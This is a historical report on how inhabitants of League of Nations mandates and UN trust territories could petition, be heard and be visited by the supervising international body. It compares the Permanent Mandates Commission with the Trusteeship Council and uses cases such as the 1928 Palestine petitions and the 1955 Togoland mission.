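# Petitions, hearings and visiting missions under the League mandates and UN trusteeship

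## Trust, supervision, voice and redress

Between 1920 and 1994 a small group of states governed territories they did not own, on the understanding that they did so for the inhabitants' benefit and answered to an international body for their conduct. The League of Nations ran the first such arrangement, the mandates system, in territories that Germany and the Ottoman Empire had lost in the First World War. The United Nations ran its successor, the trusteeship system, until the last territory under it, Palau in the western Pacific, became independent in 1994. Inhabitants with a grievance against the state that governed them could send the international body a petition, which was a written complaint or request. Under the United Nations some of them could also speak to that body in person, and it sent small groups, called visiting missions, to inspect the territories and meet their inhabitants.

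In this report, "trustee" means the governing state, which the League called a mandatory power and the United Nations called an administering authority. "Supervisor" means the international body to which the trustee answered.

### Why a trust needs a watcher

In 1950 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what remained of South Africa's mandate over South West Africa, now Namibia, after the League had ceased to exist. South Africa's lawyers compared the mandate to the private-law contract of the same name, in which a client appoints an agent, and argued that it had lapsed because the client no longer existed. McNair (1950), in *Separate Opinion by Sir Arnold McNair*, rejected the comparison. The British judge thought the English trust a much closer model, and identified principles it shares with similar forms of guardianship in other legal systems. The trustee has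 limited control over the property and may not run it for personal gain. The trustee also has a legal duty, based on confidence and conscience, to manage it for someone else, and the law prevents the trustee from absorbing it. McNair used these principles as a guide to what the founders of the mandates had meant, without importing the private law of trusts wholesale.

The comparison also shows that the inhabitants lacked the power to choose or remove those who governed them. A client can dismiss an agent and a voter can help to turn out a government, but a child whose inheritance is held in trust can neither choose nor remove the trustee, so a court has to protect the child's interests. *The Mandates System* (1945), the League secretariat's own account, described the mandatory powers as guardians and the inhabitants as wards whom the League regarded as minors. Many inhabitants disputed that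 judgement of them, but the case for outside supervision does not depend on it. Adults who can neither choose nor dismiss the person managing their affairs are as exposed as children, because without a third party the trustee is the only judge of its own conduct.

The mandates system introduced a supervisor in 1920, which earlier promises to colonised peoples had lacked. At Berlin in 1885 the powers with interests in central Africa bound themselves to care for the "moral and material well-being" of its peoples. According to the League of Nations study, they set up no permanent body to check compliance and no higher authority to which anyone could refer a claim that a power had broken its word.

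A trust can also lose its supervision later. McNair concluded that South Africa still held South West Africa on limited terms and could not annex it by its own decision, but that the duty to report had ended with the League bodies that received the reports. The majority of the Court disagreed about the duty to report and held that supervision, including petitions, had passed to the United Nations. On McNair's view, the inhabitants would still have been under a trust but would have had no body to which they could complain about it. Most colonial subjects were in roughly that position after 1945. In *Chapter XI* of the United Nations Charter, member states accepted "as a sacred trust" the duty to promote the well-being of people in all territories without full self-government, including ordinary colonies. But for ordinary colonies the Charter's drafters required only statistical and similar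 information, and made no provision for petitions or visits.

### Article 22 and the League

Article 22 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, dealt with the mandates. Its first paragraph based the system's moral claim on the principle that the well-being and development of "peoples not yet able to stand by themselves" formed "a sacred trust of civilisation", and said that the Covenant should contain securities for the performance of this trust. The second paragraph assigned the tutelage of these peoples to "advanced nations" acting on the League's behalf. The end of the Article set out the securities. Each mandatory power had to send an annual report to the League Council, the League's executive body, and a permanent commission would examine the reports and advise the Council on the observance of the mandates. The Article does not mention petitions, but the Council adopted rules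 for them in 1923.

The drafters of the League Covenant sorted the territories into three classes, largely by what they took to be the inhabitants' stage of development. Officials soon labelled these A, B and C. Class A covered the former Ottoman lands of Syria and Lebanon, Palestine and Transjordan, and Iraq. The League provisionally recognised these as independent nations that in principle needed only advice and assistance. In the B mandates (Tanganyika, Ruanda-Urundi, and the British and French parts of Togoland and the Cameroons), the trustee governed directly, subject to listed safeguards against abuses such as the slave trade. Class C consisted of South West Africa and the Pacific islands, which the trustee could govern under its own laws as an integral part of its territory. Trustees had the same duty to report in all three classes.

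The inhabitants had little part in choosing the mandatory powers or drafting the mandates. Article 22 made their wishes "a principal consideration" in choosing the mandatory power, but only for the A territories. The victorious powers drafted most of the mandates, and the Council adopted the drafts with slight changes. When the United States, which was not a League member, asked to see the drafts before they were adopted, the Council held back the B mandates, and American diplomats negotiated over the terms for about eighteen months. No inhabitants had a comparable opportunity to influence the terms, though those of Iraq came closest. Britain told the Council in 1921 that the people's desire for a national government under an Arab ruler had led it to replace the draft mandate with a treaty between Britain and the Iraqi king.

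The Permanent Mandates Commission, which Article 22 called for, first met in October 1921. It had nine members at first and ten from 1927. The Council appointed them for personal merit. Most had to come from states without mandates, and none could hold a post that made them directly dependent on their own government. This rule excluded serving officials but not retired ones, and five of the original nine members had been colonial governors, ministers or high officials.

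The Commission's main work was questioning the accredited representative, an official each mandatory power sent to explain its annual report. After the representative withdrew, the Commission drew up its observations for the Council, and the representative could attach comments. The League published the observations, the comments and the minutes, so evasive answers were at least on record.

Beyond that, the Commission could only advise. It could not bind a mandatory power, or even address a recommendation to one directly. The Council made the decisions, and it usually agreed with the Commission and passed its observations on with a request for action. The Council had taken a broad view of its task in 1920, when it adopted a Belgian report. The report argued that the Council should examine not only whether a trustee had stayed within its powers but also whether it had used them well, though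 it urged "extreme prudence" in doing so.

Two rules of procedure explain some of the prudence. McNair noted that when a mandate came before the Council, a mandatory power that was not already a member took a seat for the occasion, with full rights to speak and vote. The Council also decided by unanimity. Judge van Wyk, whom South Africa had chosen to sit in a later case about South West Africa, stressed this in a 1966 opinion, according to a summary by AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African states concerned with international law. Together, the two rules let a mandatory power block any decision about its own conduct.

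### The Charter and the Trusteeship Council

*Chapter XII* of the United Nations Charter sets out the aims of trusteeship. The first aim listed in Article 76 is international peace and security. The second, which concerns the inhabitants most directly, is their political, economic, social and educational advancement and their progress towards self-government or independence, in keeping with each territory's circumstances and "the freely expressed wishes of the peoples concerned". The third is respect for human rights, and the fourth is equal treatment for all UN members and their nationals in matters such as trade. This was a real change from Article 22 of the League Covenant, because every trust territory now had self-government or independence as its stated goal, and the inhabitants' wishes counted in deciding which.

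Those wishes carried no such weight in deciding who would govern in the meantime. Under Article 79, the "states directly concerned" agreed on the terms for each territory, including who would administer it. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, then had to approve the agreement. The procedure did not require the inhabitants' approval. The Charter also did not compel a mandatory power to convert its mandate. South Africa never did, so South West Africa remained a mandate while most other B and C territories became trust territories.

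The new supervisor was the Trusteeship Council, whose membership and powers are set out in *Chapter XIII* of the United Nations Charter. Its members were governments, each with one "specially qualified" representative. All the administering authorities belonged, as did any permanent member of the Security Council that administered no trust territory. The General Assembly elected enough other members to make the numbers of administering and non-administering members equal. Each member had one vote, and decisions needed a simple majority of those voting, so no administering authority could block a decision alone, as a mandatory power could in the League Council. But if the administering authorities all voted together, they could defeat a proposal by producing a tie.

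Another difference, according to Van Wyk, was that the Charter provided no body of independent experts like the Mandates Commission. The contrast is fair, although the trustee in question had appointed Van Wyk as a judge. In 1942 the League's acting head, Sean Lester, had reported that some people thought supervision should become more effective and "more independent of national control". The Charter's drafters gave the supervisory body stronger means of investigation but replaced the experts with governments.

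Under Article 87 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly and, under its authority, the Trusteeship Council may consider the trustee's reports, accept petitions, provide for periodic visits, and take other actions that fit the trusteeship agreements. The Charter thus provided for both petitions and visits, whereas the League had only a procedural rule for petitions and no provision for visits. However, the Council examines petitions "in consultation with the administering authority" and agrees the times of visits with it. The open-ended power to take other actions might have been the broadest, but the United Nations' *Article 87*, the organisation's survey of its own practice, records that neither body relied on it in the period covered, the mid-1950s.

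According to the same survey, the Trusteeship Council, like the Commission before it, spent much of its time questioning a trustee's representative about an annual report, often over several meetings. It then sent its conclusions and recommendations to the General Assembly. Inhabitants could also be heard by the Assembly's Fourth Committee, which dealt with trusteeship and colonial questions. All UN members sat on this committee, and the administering authorities were a small minority.

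The Charter allowed a trusteeship agreement to designate a "strategic area". The United States obtained that status for the islands it took over from Japan, the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands, which was the only territory to have it. The Trusteeship Council examined conditions there too, but it reported to the Security Council, where the United States had a veto.

### Voice, redress and four questions

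An inhabitant who wrote to Geneva or New York could hope for voice, inspection or redress. Voice is the ability to put a complaint before someone other than the trustee. A petition provides it in writing, and an oral hearing, at which the petitioner appears before the supervisor, adds the chance to answer questions and reply to the trustee's version. In an inspection, the supervisor visits the territory and may notice things that nobody has dared to write about. Redress is compensation, or a change in the trustee's conduct, that answers a justified complaint. Voice does not guarantee redress, because a supervisor may read a petition carefully and hear its author but still leave everything as it was.

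The League of Nations study gives petitions two purposes: to let people "secure redress for any wrongs done them" and to give the Commission another source of information. A petition can serve the second purpose without the first, for example if the Commission learns about land policy from it but the petitioner never gets the land back.

Consent means agreeing to the trustee or to the terms before they take effect, so a right to complain afterwards does not supply it. Voting lets people choose or remove those who govern them, whereas a petitioner asks the trustee's supervisor to intervene and has no say in what the supervisor does. A lawsuit obliges a court to rule on a claim, and the ruling binds the parties. The mandates provided for lawsuits only between states. A League member could take a mandatory power to the Permanent Court of International Justice over the meaning or application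 of a mandate, and in Tanganyika it could also sue on behalf of its own nationals. A foreign trader's government could therefore take the trader's claim to the Court, but a Tanganyikan had no government that could do so, because the one that represented Tanganyika abroad was the one the claim would be against.

How much a petitioner could expect from either system depended on who carried the complaint, who was heard, who visited the territory, and who could order a remedy. A messenger with an interest in the outcome can delay a complaint, comment on it first, or frighten people out of making it. Who is heard and who visits determine whether the supervisor has anything to compare with the trustee's account. Both supervisors could request a remedy, so it matters whether either could also order one.

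| | League mandates | UN trusteeship |
|---|---|---|
| **Who carries the complaint?** | The mandatory power, for petitions from inhabitants; it may add its comments | The petitioner, who may write directly to the United Nations; the administering authority comments afterwards |
| **Who is heard?** | The accredited representative; the League refused formal hearings to petitioners | The administering authority's representative, and some petitioners, before the Trusteeship Council or the Fourth Committee |
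| **Who goes to look?** | No one on the Commission's behalf | Visiting missions, at times agreed with the administering authority |
| **Who can order a remedy?** | Not the Commission, which advises; the Council decides, with the mandatory power voting, and usually requests action | Neither the Trusteeship Council nor the General Assembly; both recommend |

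## Written petitions under the League

The Covenant did not provide for a right to petition the League, so the right rested on rules of procedure that the League Council adopted on 31 January 1923. The International Court of Justice's *South-West Africa Cases; Advisory Opinion Concerning the International Status* (1950) preserved the right for South West Africa after the Council ceased to exist.

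Some governments that held mandates were uneasy about petitions before the League Council made rules for them. At the League Assembly of September 1922, Sir James Allen, a delegate of New Zealand, which governed Western Samoa under mandate, warned against letting inhabitants write directly to the Permanent Mandates Commission. He argued that agitators might have misled the petitioners and that the administrator would have had no chance to comment. The Council's rules fully met this objection by requiring petitions from inside a territory to go through its government, which was usually the government they complained about.

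The procedure took several years to settle. The Commission passed further resolutions on petitions at successive sessions, and in 1927 the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, a news service, reported that it had still not codified them. The Commission adopted a summary at its session that autumn, according to the International Court of Justice's *Admissibility of Hearings of Petitioners by the Committee on South West Africa*, a volume of papers from a 1956 case. The League sold the rules and the summary as cheap pamphlets. According to the sales list printed with its *Minutes of the Eighteenth Session* (1930), it sold the rules in French and English, languages that few people in the territories could read.

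### The route to Geneva

An inhabitant first gave the petition to the mandatory power. According to the 1945 League of Nations account, the power could attach any comments it thought desirable before sending the petition on. The Commission then decided whether the petition was receivable, meaning fit for examination under the rules.

Petitions from anyone else, such as a society in London or an emigrant in Chile, went to the Commission's chairman, who considered each petition's contents and how authoritative and disinterested its author was. The chairman rejected the obviously trivial ones, sent the rest to the mandatory power for its observations, and had to report the rejections to the Commission. These reports became regular business. The League of Nations (1931) minutes for June of that year list a report on petitions "rejected as not deserving the Commission's attention", and the League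 of Nations (1931) minutes for November list another.

The route a petition took therefore depended on whether its author was an inhabitant, and it was not always clear who counted as one. *Petitions procedure*, an inventory of League archive files, lists a 1928 file on how to define "inhabitant of mandated territories" for this purpose.

One member of the Commission, the rapporteur, then studied the petition and the trustee's comments and drafted a report. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Fourteenth Session* (1928) show that in October and November of that year, Lord Lugard, a British former colonial governor, reported on a petition from South West Africa, Merlin of France on one from Iraq, and Sakenobe of Japan on two concerning Syria and Lebanon. None of the rapporteurs on petitions at that session dealt with a territory that their own government administered. The Commission discussed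 each draft, settled its conclusions and sent them to the Council.

A petition from Palestine went through all these stages in 1928. The president of the Palestine Arab Congress sent a telegram asking for a parliamentary government, and Britain forwarded it to Geneva with observations dated 24 July. William Rappard, the Commission's Swiss member, reported on it, and the Commission considered his report on 9 November.

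A member state's representative introduced the Commission's work to the Council, the only body that could act on a complaint. In 1938 Romania's representative did this in a report on the Commission's June session. The report, the League of Nations' *Permanent Mandates Commission* (1938), is dated 15 September, twelve weeks after the session closed. It covers annual reports on six mandates as well as petitions about Palestine, Syria and Lebanon, Tanganyika, and British Togoland, so any one complaint was a small part of the material before the Council.

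### What a petition could not contest

The Commission refused to examine petitions that were anonymous or that repeated a recent petition without important new information. It also refused disputes that the courts had competence to decide, appeals against the decisions of properly constituted courts, and complaints that were incompatible with the Covenant or the mandate. The League of Nations account gives these grounds as examples, so the Commission could refuse petitions for other reasons.

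Under the rule about courts, petitioners had to take a dispute to the territory's courts if those courts could hear it, and they could not appeal to Geneva once the courts had ruled. This protected judges from political interference, but it also meant that a wrong covered by local law might never come before the Commission, even if the petitioner complained that the courts had failed. The Commission did not always apply the rule strictly. In 1928 it examined a petition from the Bahá'ís of Baghdad that objected to a final judgment.

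The ban on complaints against the mandate mattered most in Palestine. In the Balfour Declaration of November 1917 the British government had promised to support a national home for the Jewish people there, and the Council had written that promise into the mandate. In November 1928 the Commission declined to consider telegrams from Arab communities in Santiago, Chile, and in Paris protesting against the Declaration. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency, citing the published minutes, reported that the Commission refused because the telegrams were directed against the terms of the mandate. The same rule applied to petitions from people living in Palestine, who could complain about how Britain carried out the mandate but not that the mandate itself was unjust.

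The Commission had accepted the same limit four years earlier. In the League of Nations' *Report on the Work of the Fifth (Extraordinary) Session of the Commission* (1924), it told the Council that its duty was to advise on the observance of the mandates and that it could not comment on their contents. A good argument for this limit is that someone appointed to check that a guardian follows the terms of a trust has no authority to write new ones. If the Commission had reopened the mandates' terms whenever it received a protest, it would have been doing the Council's job.

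The inhabitants had nowhere else to take the objection. The Council had approved the terms and could have reconsidered them, but petitions could reach it only through the Commission. The rule also left no way to argue that a mandate conflicted with the Covenant it was supposed to carry out. The Commission knew that this was an issue in Palestine. In the 1924 League of Nations report, it described the paramount duty under Article 22 as administration in the inhabitants' interests, noted the instruction to help establish a Jewish national home, and said that it was not for the Commission "to contrast" the two principles. A petitioner who relied on Article 22 to challenge the mandate was asking the Commission to contrast them.

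Complaints about the way Britain applied the mandate fared better. Arab opponents of the national home also objected to the scale of Jewish immigration, and the Commission was willing to press Britain on this. It told the Council in 1924 that immigration had perhaps not always stayed within what the economy could absorb, and asked for the immigrants' numbers, occupations and places of origin. Petitioners who understood the rules therefore had reason to write about the pace of immigration rather than object to the national home itself.

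The Palestine Arab Congress's petition for a parliament was receivable but failed. The petitioners complained of ten years of absolute colonial rule and pointed to neighbouring Arab countries that had some form of parliamentary government. Article 2 of the mandate partly supported them, since it provided for the development of self-governing institutions. Britain offered no observations, saying that its annual report already dealt with the subject. Rappard advised that only the mandatory power could determine the form of government, and that the Commission should not criticise a regime consistent with the Covenant and the mandate. He added that a free democratic government would end the mandatory power's authority and so breach the mandate. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, the Commission struck out this last explanation as superfluous and approved the rest.

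Rappard's unwanted explanation was more candid. The Commission had already recorded in the 1924 report that talks on a legislative council broke down because the Arabs wanted seats in proportion to their numbers and the administration would not admit a majority determined to oppose the national home. By calling the form of government a matter for Britain's discretion, the Commission avoided saying that the mandate itself was an obstacle to majority rule.

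The ruling also narrowed what a petition could achieve elsewhere. The telegrams from Santiago and Paris failed because they attacked something the mandate had fixed, and the Congress failed because it wanted to change something the mandate left to Britain. A petitioner could hope to succeed by proving that a mandatory power had broken the mandate, but had much less chance by showing that it had governed badly within its powers. This limit is hard to reconcile with the broad view of supervision the Council had taken in 1920.

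### The trustee as messenger

The League's records show some of the dangers of an interested messenger much more clearly than others.

Delay is the easiest to show, because the minutes give dates. The Kaoko Land- und Minengesellschaft, a land and mining company in South West Africa, petitioned on 5 March 1926. The South African government forwarded the petition with its observations twenty-eight months later, on 4 July 1928, and the Commission took it up that November. Britain and New Zealand could work much faster, but no deadline forced South Africa to do the same. The Zionist Organisation petitioned on 12 October 1928 about an incident the month before at the Wailing Wall in Jerusalem, and British observations followed on 29 October, while the Commission was in session. The Evening Post's *Samoan Petition* (1928) reported that New Zealand delivered a Samoan petition in May 1928, in time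 for a session in June.

The trustee was not always to blame when the Commission considered a petition long after its date. In November 1928 the Commission also considered a petition that members of the Rehoboth Community of South West Africa had dated 26 November 1926. It had already discussed a written petition from the community in mid-1927, so at least some of the delay occurred in Geneva.

A petitioner had no regular opportunity to answer the trustee's comments, and the ban on repetition made it difficult to do so in a second petition. Someone who read the comments in the published minutes and wrote back to dispute them had to supply important new information, and might have none. The Commission had few means of deciding between the two accounts. According to Hansard (1926), a speaker in the House of Commons pointed out in December 1926 that the Commission had to rely on written reports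 and on questioning the trustees' representatives because it had no local machinery. In June of that year the Commission itself had told the Council that it sometimes could not form a definite opinion on whether a petition was well founded.

The League routinely consulted the mandatory powers about petitions, even when the complaint was about the supervision of those powers. In June 1929 the League of Nations Union, a British society that campaigned for the League, petitioned about the supervision procedure. The League of Nations (1930) minutes include the petition and the mandatory powers' observations on it.

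Deterrence leaves much less evidence, because people who decide not to petition rarely record why. But the rules gave them good reason to hesitate. Inhabitants had to send their petitions through the mandatory power and could not do so anonymously, so they had to give their names to the officials they were accusing. The ban on anonymous petitions was sensible in itself, since nobody can check an unsigned accusation or ask its author for details. Combined with the requirement to go through the mandatory power, however, it meant that a trader who needed a licence or a chief who held office at the governor's pleasure took a risk that someone writing from London did not. It is impossible to say how many people this risk kept silent.

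Suppression is even harder to trace in the League's files, because a petition that an official withheld never reached Geneva. There are records of the chairman's decisions on outside petitions, and *Petitions procedure* lists a file of reports on rejected petitions from 1928 to 1932. The 1945 League of Nations account describes no comparable report from the mandatory powers on the petitions they had received. When a governor forwarded no petitions, the League would have had little way to tell whether anyone had complained.

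South West Africa's history after the League shows how much petitioning depended on the mandatory power's cooperation. Despite the International Court's opinion of 1950, the UN General Assembly was still inviting South Africa in December 1955 to submit reports and any petitions it received. South Africa's resistance was visible, but a mandatory power that answered every letter from Geneva while withholding a few petitions would have been far harder to catch.

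### How many petitions arrived

The number of petitions at the session of October and November 1928 depends on which ones are counted. The narrowest useful count covers only petitions on which the Commission printed a rapporteur's report. A wider count covers every petition that the minutes list for discussion between 8 and 12 November, including the two telegrams that the Commission refused. Both counts below treat each separately dated petition or telegram as one, however many people signed it, and leave out the further messages that the Commission received about the Wailing Wall incident.

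| Territory | Petitions with a rapporteur's report | Petitions listed for 8–12 November |
|---|---|---|
| Palestine | 2 | 4 |
| Syria and Lebanon | 2 | 2 |
| Palestine and Syria jointly | 0 | 1 |
| Iraq | 2 | 2 |
| South West Africa | 2 | 3 |
| Western Samoa | 1 | 1 |
| Togoland under French mandate | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **9** | **14** |

The figures give an idea of who used the procedure, although one session cannot represent the system's whole history, and the incident at the Wailing Wall had just drawn attention to Palestine. The A mandates, with their political parties, newspapers and emigrant communities, account for six of the nine petitions in the narrow count and nine of the fourteen in the wide one. Some petitioners were far from powerless, including a mining company, the Zionist Organisation and the Anti-Slavery and Aborigines Protection Society in London.

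Neither count includes a petition from Tanganyika or Ruanda-Urundi, the most populous African mandates, or from New Guinea, Nauru or the Japanese islands. People in these territories may have had fewer grievances that year, but they may equally have lacked someone who could write in a European language, or have thought it unwise to hand a complaint to the district officer. By 1930 the Commission had received a petition on behalf of Wan Cabrera, an inhabitant of Saipan in the Japanese islands, and in 1938 it examined petitions about Tanganyika.

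### The case for going through the trustee

The League defended the procedure by arguing that mandatory powers were in a delicate position and that it was "desirable not to lessen" their authority. According to the 1945 League of Nations account, tutelage implies confidence in the guardian, so supervision should not be mistrustful. The League also wanted to discourage slander, and saw sorting petitions as a way to separate serious complaints from those inspired by ill will.

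Allen's worry in 1922 was reasonable up to a point. A supervisor thousands of kilometres away should not condemn an administrator without hearing the other side, and some petitions were bound to be false or malicious. These are reasons to let the trustee comment on petitions, but it can do that without being the one to deliver them. Under the League's own rules, when a society in London complained, the chairman received the petition and then asked for observations from the mandatory power, which could respond to the petition but not block it.

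The argument that sending petitions through the trustee protected the governor's authority is harder to dismiss. In a territory where a few officials governed a large population, a governor might lose control if people came to believe that Geneva could overrule him, and the inhabitants would suffer from any disorder that followed. But the procedure did little to prevent that belief, because a petition was an appeal to an authority above the governor whatever route it took, and the League published the results. The procedure mainly ensured that the governor could learn of a complaint before anyone else did.

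That advance knowledge could have helped petitioners. A governor who read a complaint about a corrupt official might have dismissed the official long before the Commission next met. The League could have secured this benefit without making the governor the only channel for petitions, either by requiring petitioners to send the governor a copy or by setting a deadline for the governor's reply.

The League also let criticism reach the Commission by other means. Its secretariat collected parliamentary debates, scholarly studies and newspaper articles about the mandates and passed them to the members without going through the mandatory powers. The Commission could therefore receive a journalist's article about forced labour directly, although a petition from one of the labourers had to go through the government. The director of the secretariat's mandates section assured the Commission that such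 documents would never be the sole basis for any intervention, so labourers still had good reason to petition.

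## Written petitions under the United Nations

On 23 April 1947 the Trusteeship Council approved rules that let anyone, inside or outside the trust territories, send a petition directly to the Secretary-General of the United Nations. The United Nations' *Rules of Procedure for the Trusteeship Council* (1947) also allowed people to submit petitions through the governing power, as they had under the League, or hand them to a visiting mission. A letter, telegram or memorandum counted as a petition if it concerned the affairs of a trust territory or the working of the trusteeship system.

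### The debate over Mr. X

The Council debated petitions over several meetings, and some petitions had already arrived. Nine delegates attended, five of them from administering authorities: Australia, Belgium, France, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Iraq had been a mandate until 1932. Its delegate, Khalidy, argued for direct petitions, according to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Fifth Meeting* (1947), the record for 31 March. He said that someone who wants to accuse Mr. X does not submit the accusation to Mr. X, and that he saw no reason to have a Trusteeship Council if inhabitants had to take their accusations to the administering authority.

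New Zealand's delegate, Sir Carl Berendsen, answered him the next day. Berendsen had been the official responsible for New Zealand's dependent territories, including Western Samoa, for fifteen years and had attended meetings of the Permanent Mandates Commission. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Sixth Meeting* (1947) records that he conceded Khalidy had a point, but said this Mr. X was also responsible for the peace and welfare of many thousands of people, and the Council should not give the impression that anyone could go behind his back. He proposed that inhabitants send their petitions through the administering authority, which would have to forward them at once by airmail. Petitioners could also publish their petitions and post a copy to the Secretary-General.

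This would have been a clear improvement on the League's rule. With a copy already in New York, an official would have had nothing to gain by losing or delaying the original. But the plan would not have helped anyone too frightened to complain through the local government. The day before, Ryckmans, the Belgian delegate, had warned of a related danger that an administering authority given three months to comment on a petition before forwarding it might use the time to press the petitioner to withdraw. He was unlikely to exaggerate the risk, since he had long experience as a colonial administrator and represented a government that ran a trust territory.

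Sayre, the Council's American president, pointed out that it could not stop petitioners from writing directly to the Secretary-General or going to the newspapers. If the Council made the official channel slow, people would avoid it. China's delegate, Liu Chieh, made the same point to the administering authorities, which presumably wanted people to use their channel.

Several delegates who accepted direct petitions still worried about what the Council would receive. Ryckmans objected that anyone on earth could put any subject on the Council's agenda by calling it a petition. Makin of Australia expected worthless petitions to get in the way of serious ones and wanted the Council to be able to strike the worthless ones from its agenda. Garreau of France proposed that a small committee sort the petitions first and advise the Council which to reject, so that their number would not overwhelm it.

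Poynton, a British Colonial Office official, told a story to show what kind of petitions to expect. In 1937 he was secretary of a commission investigating riots in Trinidad, and on his first day a man came to complain that the oil companies would not let him go on strike. The man had no job, and had walked about forty miles to apply for one so that he would be entitled to strike. Poynton thought visiting missions could settle such cases on the spot without troubling the United Nations. The story is weaker evidence for this than he supposed, because a man who walks forty miles to look for work in a colony that has just had riots has told a commission of inquiry something useful, even if his complaint makes no sense as stated. Makin, who shared the worry about worthless petitions, insisted that missions report to the Council even on matters they had settled locally.

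### Who should see a petition, and when

The delegates disagreed more sharply over whether Council members should see a petition before the administering authority had commented on it. Ryckmans, Garreau and Berendsen thought the Secretary-General should hold each petition back until the authority had commented. Berendsen said the governments represented on the Council would be the real judges, and for weeks they would have only one side of the case. Ryckmans complained that he had already formed a false idea of the petitions he had received, because they came without a reply.

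Padilla Nervo of Mexico thought the fear exaggerated. He pointed out that the Security Council circulated one government's accusations against another before the accused had replied, even though those accusations concerned peace and security. He could not imagine the Trusteeship Council choosing not to see a document its own secretariat had received. Gerig of the United States added that if the trustee's comments came two months after the petition, they would probably make the stronger impression, so any disadvantage might fall on the petitioner.

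Mexico's view prevailed, and rule 85 required the Secretary-General to circulate every written petition promptly to the Council's members, except those relating to a strategic area. Gerig had asked for that exception for the United States, explaining that a petition might come from a part of such an area that was closed for security reasons.

UN staff, by contrast, got little freedom to add information of their own. Victor Hoo, the assistant secretary-general, assured the delegates that his staff did not want to judge petitions, but asked whether they could use the months before a session to prepare factual studies. Liu was in favour, because if a petition came from an obscure village he knew nothing about, he would want to learn something of its history and customs. Khalidy was against, because he thought that selecting facts was itself a comment, and a dangerous one. Under the final rules,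 the Secretary-General could make statements on a matter before the Council only if its president or a committee chairman invited him to.

Poynton supported this restriction with another story. As a junior official he had spent a long time analysing an impressive petition with twelve pages of signatures, until the colony's governor reported that only the first page was genuine. A government clerk had taken a bribe to transfer the other eleven from an old petition about something else, and several of the supposed signatories were dead. Poynton concluded that the only way to get the facts was from the administering authority.

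The story shows that a supervisor needs someone with local knowledge, but not that this has to be the trustee. The governor's report was convincing because others could check it, using the earlier petition and the dates of the deaths. Without independent staff work, the Council would often have to choose between a petitioner's account and a government's with no such evidence for either.

### How the new rules worked

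An administering authority that received a petition had to send it promptly to the Secretary-General. It could comment then, later or not at all, but it had no right to keep the petition. The rules set no fixed deadline for forwarding, so a government could still delay, but petitioners could now bypass it.

Poynton had explained in the debate that the United Nations regarded the government in London as the administering authority of Tanganyika, but to a petitioner in Dar es Salaam it was the local administration. If the time allowed for comment ran from a petition's arrival in London, he said, suspicious people would see that local officials could "fool about" with it for years beforehand. Rule 86 dealt with this by counting the time from when either the local authority or the home government received the petition. The Council would normally consider a petition at its next regular session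 if the administering authority had received it at least two months earlier. The authority was supposed to send any observations, "wherever possible", fourteen days before the session opened.

Petitions could still wait a long time. The Council planned to open its sessions in the second half of June and of November. A petition that reached a governor on 1 October would miss the deadline for November and would normally wait more than eight months, until June. The Council could take urgent cases sooner, after consulting the administering authority. South Africa once took twenty-eight months to forward a petition to the League, which would have plainly breached the new rules.

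Petitioners could now give a petition to a visiting mission or send it directly to New York, so the trustee could no longer suppress a complaint, and a governor could no longer be sure of hearing about it first. But he would still learn who had made it, because a mission had to give the local authority a copy of any petition it accepted, and petitions sent to New York went to the trustee for comment. Signing a petition therefore remained a risk.

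The rules on subject matter also changed, narrowing the gap that the League's rule about courts had left. Petitions against court judgments normally remained inadmissible, as did disputes that the courts could decide. But rule 81 let people petition against legislation as incompatible with the UN Charter or the trusteeship agreement, even if the courts had already decided cases under that legislation. For example, a farmer fined under a land law could not ask the Council to cancel the fine, but he could ask whether the law was consistent with the trust.

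The Council also dropped the League's ban on complaints against the terms of the trust. The Mandates Commission's justification for the ban did not apply to the Council, since rule 104 allowed it to make recommendations to the General Assembly about altering trusteeship agreements. Inhabitants could therefore object in writing to the arrangement itself, as tens of thousands of people in West Africa did in 1955.

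### From the committee to the resolution

The rules provided for an *ad hoc* committee, with equal numbers of members from administering and non-administering states, to look through the petitions at the start of a session. It could make a preliminary examination but could not appraise the substance of a petition. The UN Trusteeship Council (1947) record for 25 November reports that a committee chaired by Ryckmans had agreed unanimously that the Council could receive one of the petitions but could not examine it, and left the Council to decide whether it could take any action. Early in 1949, according to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Seventh Meeting* (1949), the members assigned to screen petitions were Belgium and the United States, which governed trust territories, and Mexico and the Soviet Union, which did not.

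By the mid-1950s a Standing Committee on Petitions did this work and had a larger role. The United Nations survey of practice under Article 87 describes a revised rule that required the committee to report on each petition and recommend what the Council should do. The committee had the administering authority's written observations when it examined a petition, and the authority could send a special representative who knew the territory. The committee then usually drafted a resolution for the Council to adopt. The resolution first drew the petitioner's attention to the observations of the authority and its representative, then added any recommendations the committee thought necessary.

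When it added none, a petitioner who had written to the UN about a government received, in substance, that government's answer. The procedure still had some value, because it obliged the trustee to give reasons in front of other governments and the Secretary-General to send the petitioner the official records of any public meeting at which the Council examined the petition. A petitioner who found an error in the reply could write again, since the 1947 rules did not ban repeat petitions. But the standard resolution did not require the Council to say whose account it believed.

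The full procedure applied mainly to individual grievances. If a petition raised a general question that the Council already considered regularly, the Council used it as background for its yearly examination of the territory. For example, a claim for compensation over lost land would go through the committee and end in its own resolution, while a demand for an elected legislature would normally be filed with the papers for the annual review, and the petitioner would get no separate ruling.

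A demand for a legislature belonged in the Council's yearly questioning of the trustee's representative, where it might carry more weight than in a short resolution. But no member was obliged to mention the petition, and the petitioner would find it hard to tell whether anyone had. The published outcome could also lack detail. In the mid-1950s, as an experiment, the Council wrote full reports on most territories only every third year, with shorter accounts of recent progress in between.

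The League had at least given the Palestine Arab Congress reasons for refusing its petition for a parliament. Under UN practice in the 1950s, a similar petition would probably have counted as a general question. It would have reached New York more easily but been less likely to get its own answer.

### The letters of 1955

Up to August 1956, the Council had reportedly disposed of 2,624 petitions under the full procedure and 416 general or anonymous ones. According to the survey, the agenda grew at each of the four sessions it covers, and the Council carried forward 219 petitions from the mid-1956 session for lack of time or other reasons. Much of the increase came from West Africa, where the Council sent two visiting missions in 1955.

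One visiting mission went to British and French Togoland in August and September, with instructions to report on whether the two territories should unite and on the future of British Togoland. It received more than 200,000 communications, most of them slogans or short statements in favour of one of the political alternatives. The mission passed fewer than 100 to the Secretary-General for circulation as petitions. It treated the rest as information for its own use, as the amended rules allowed.

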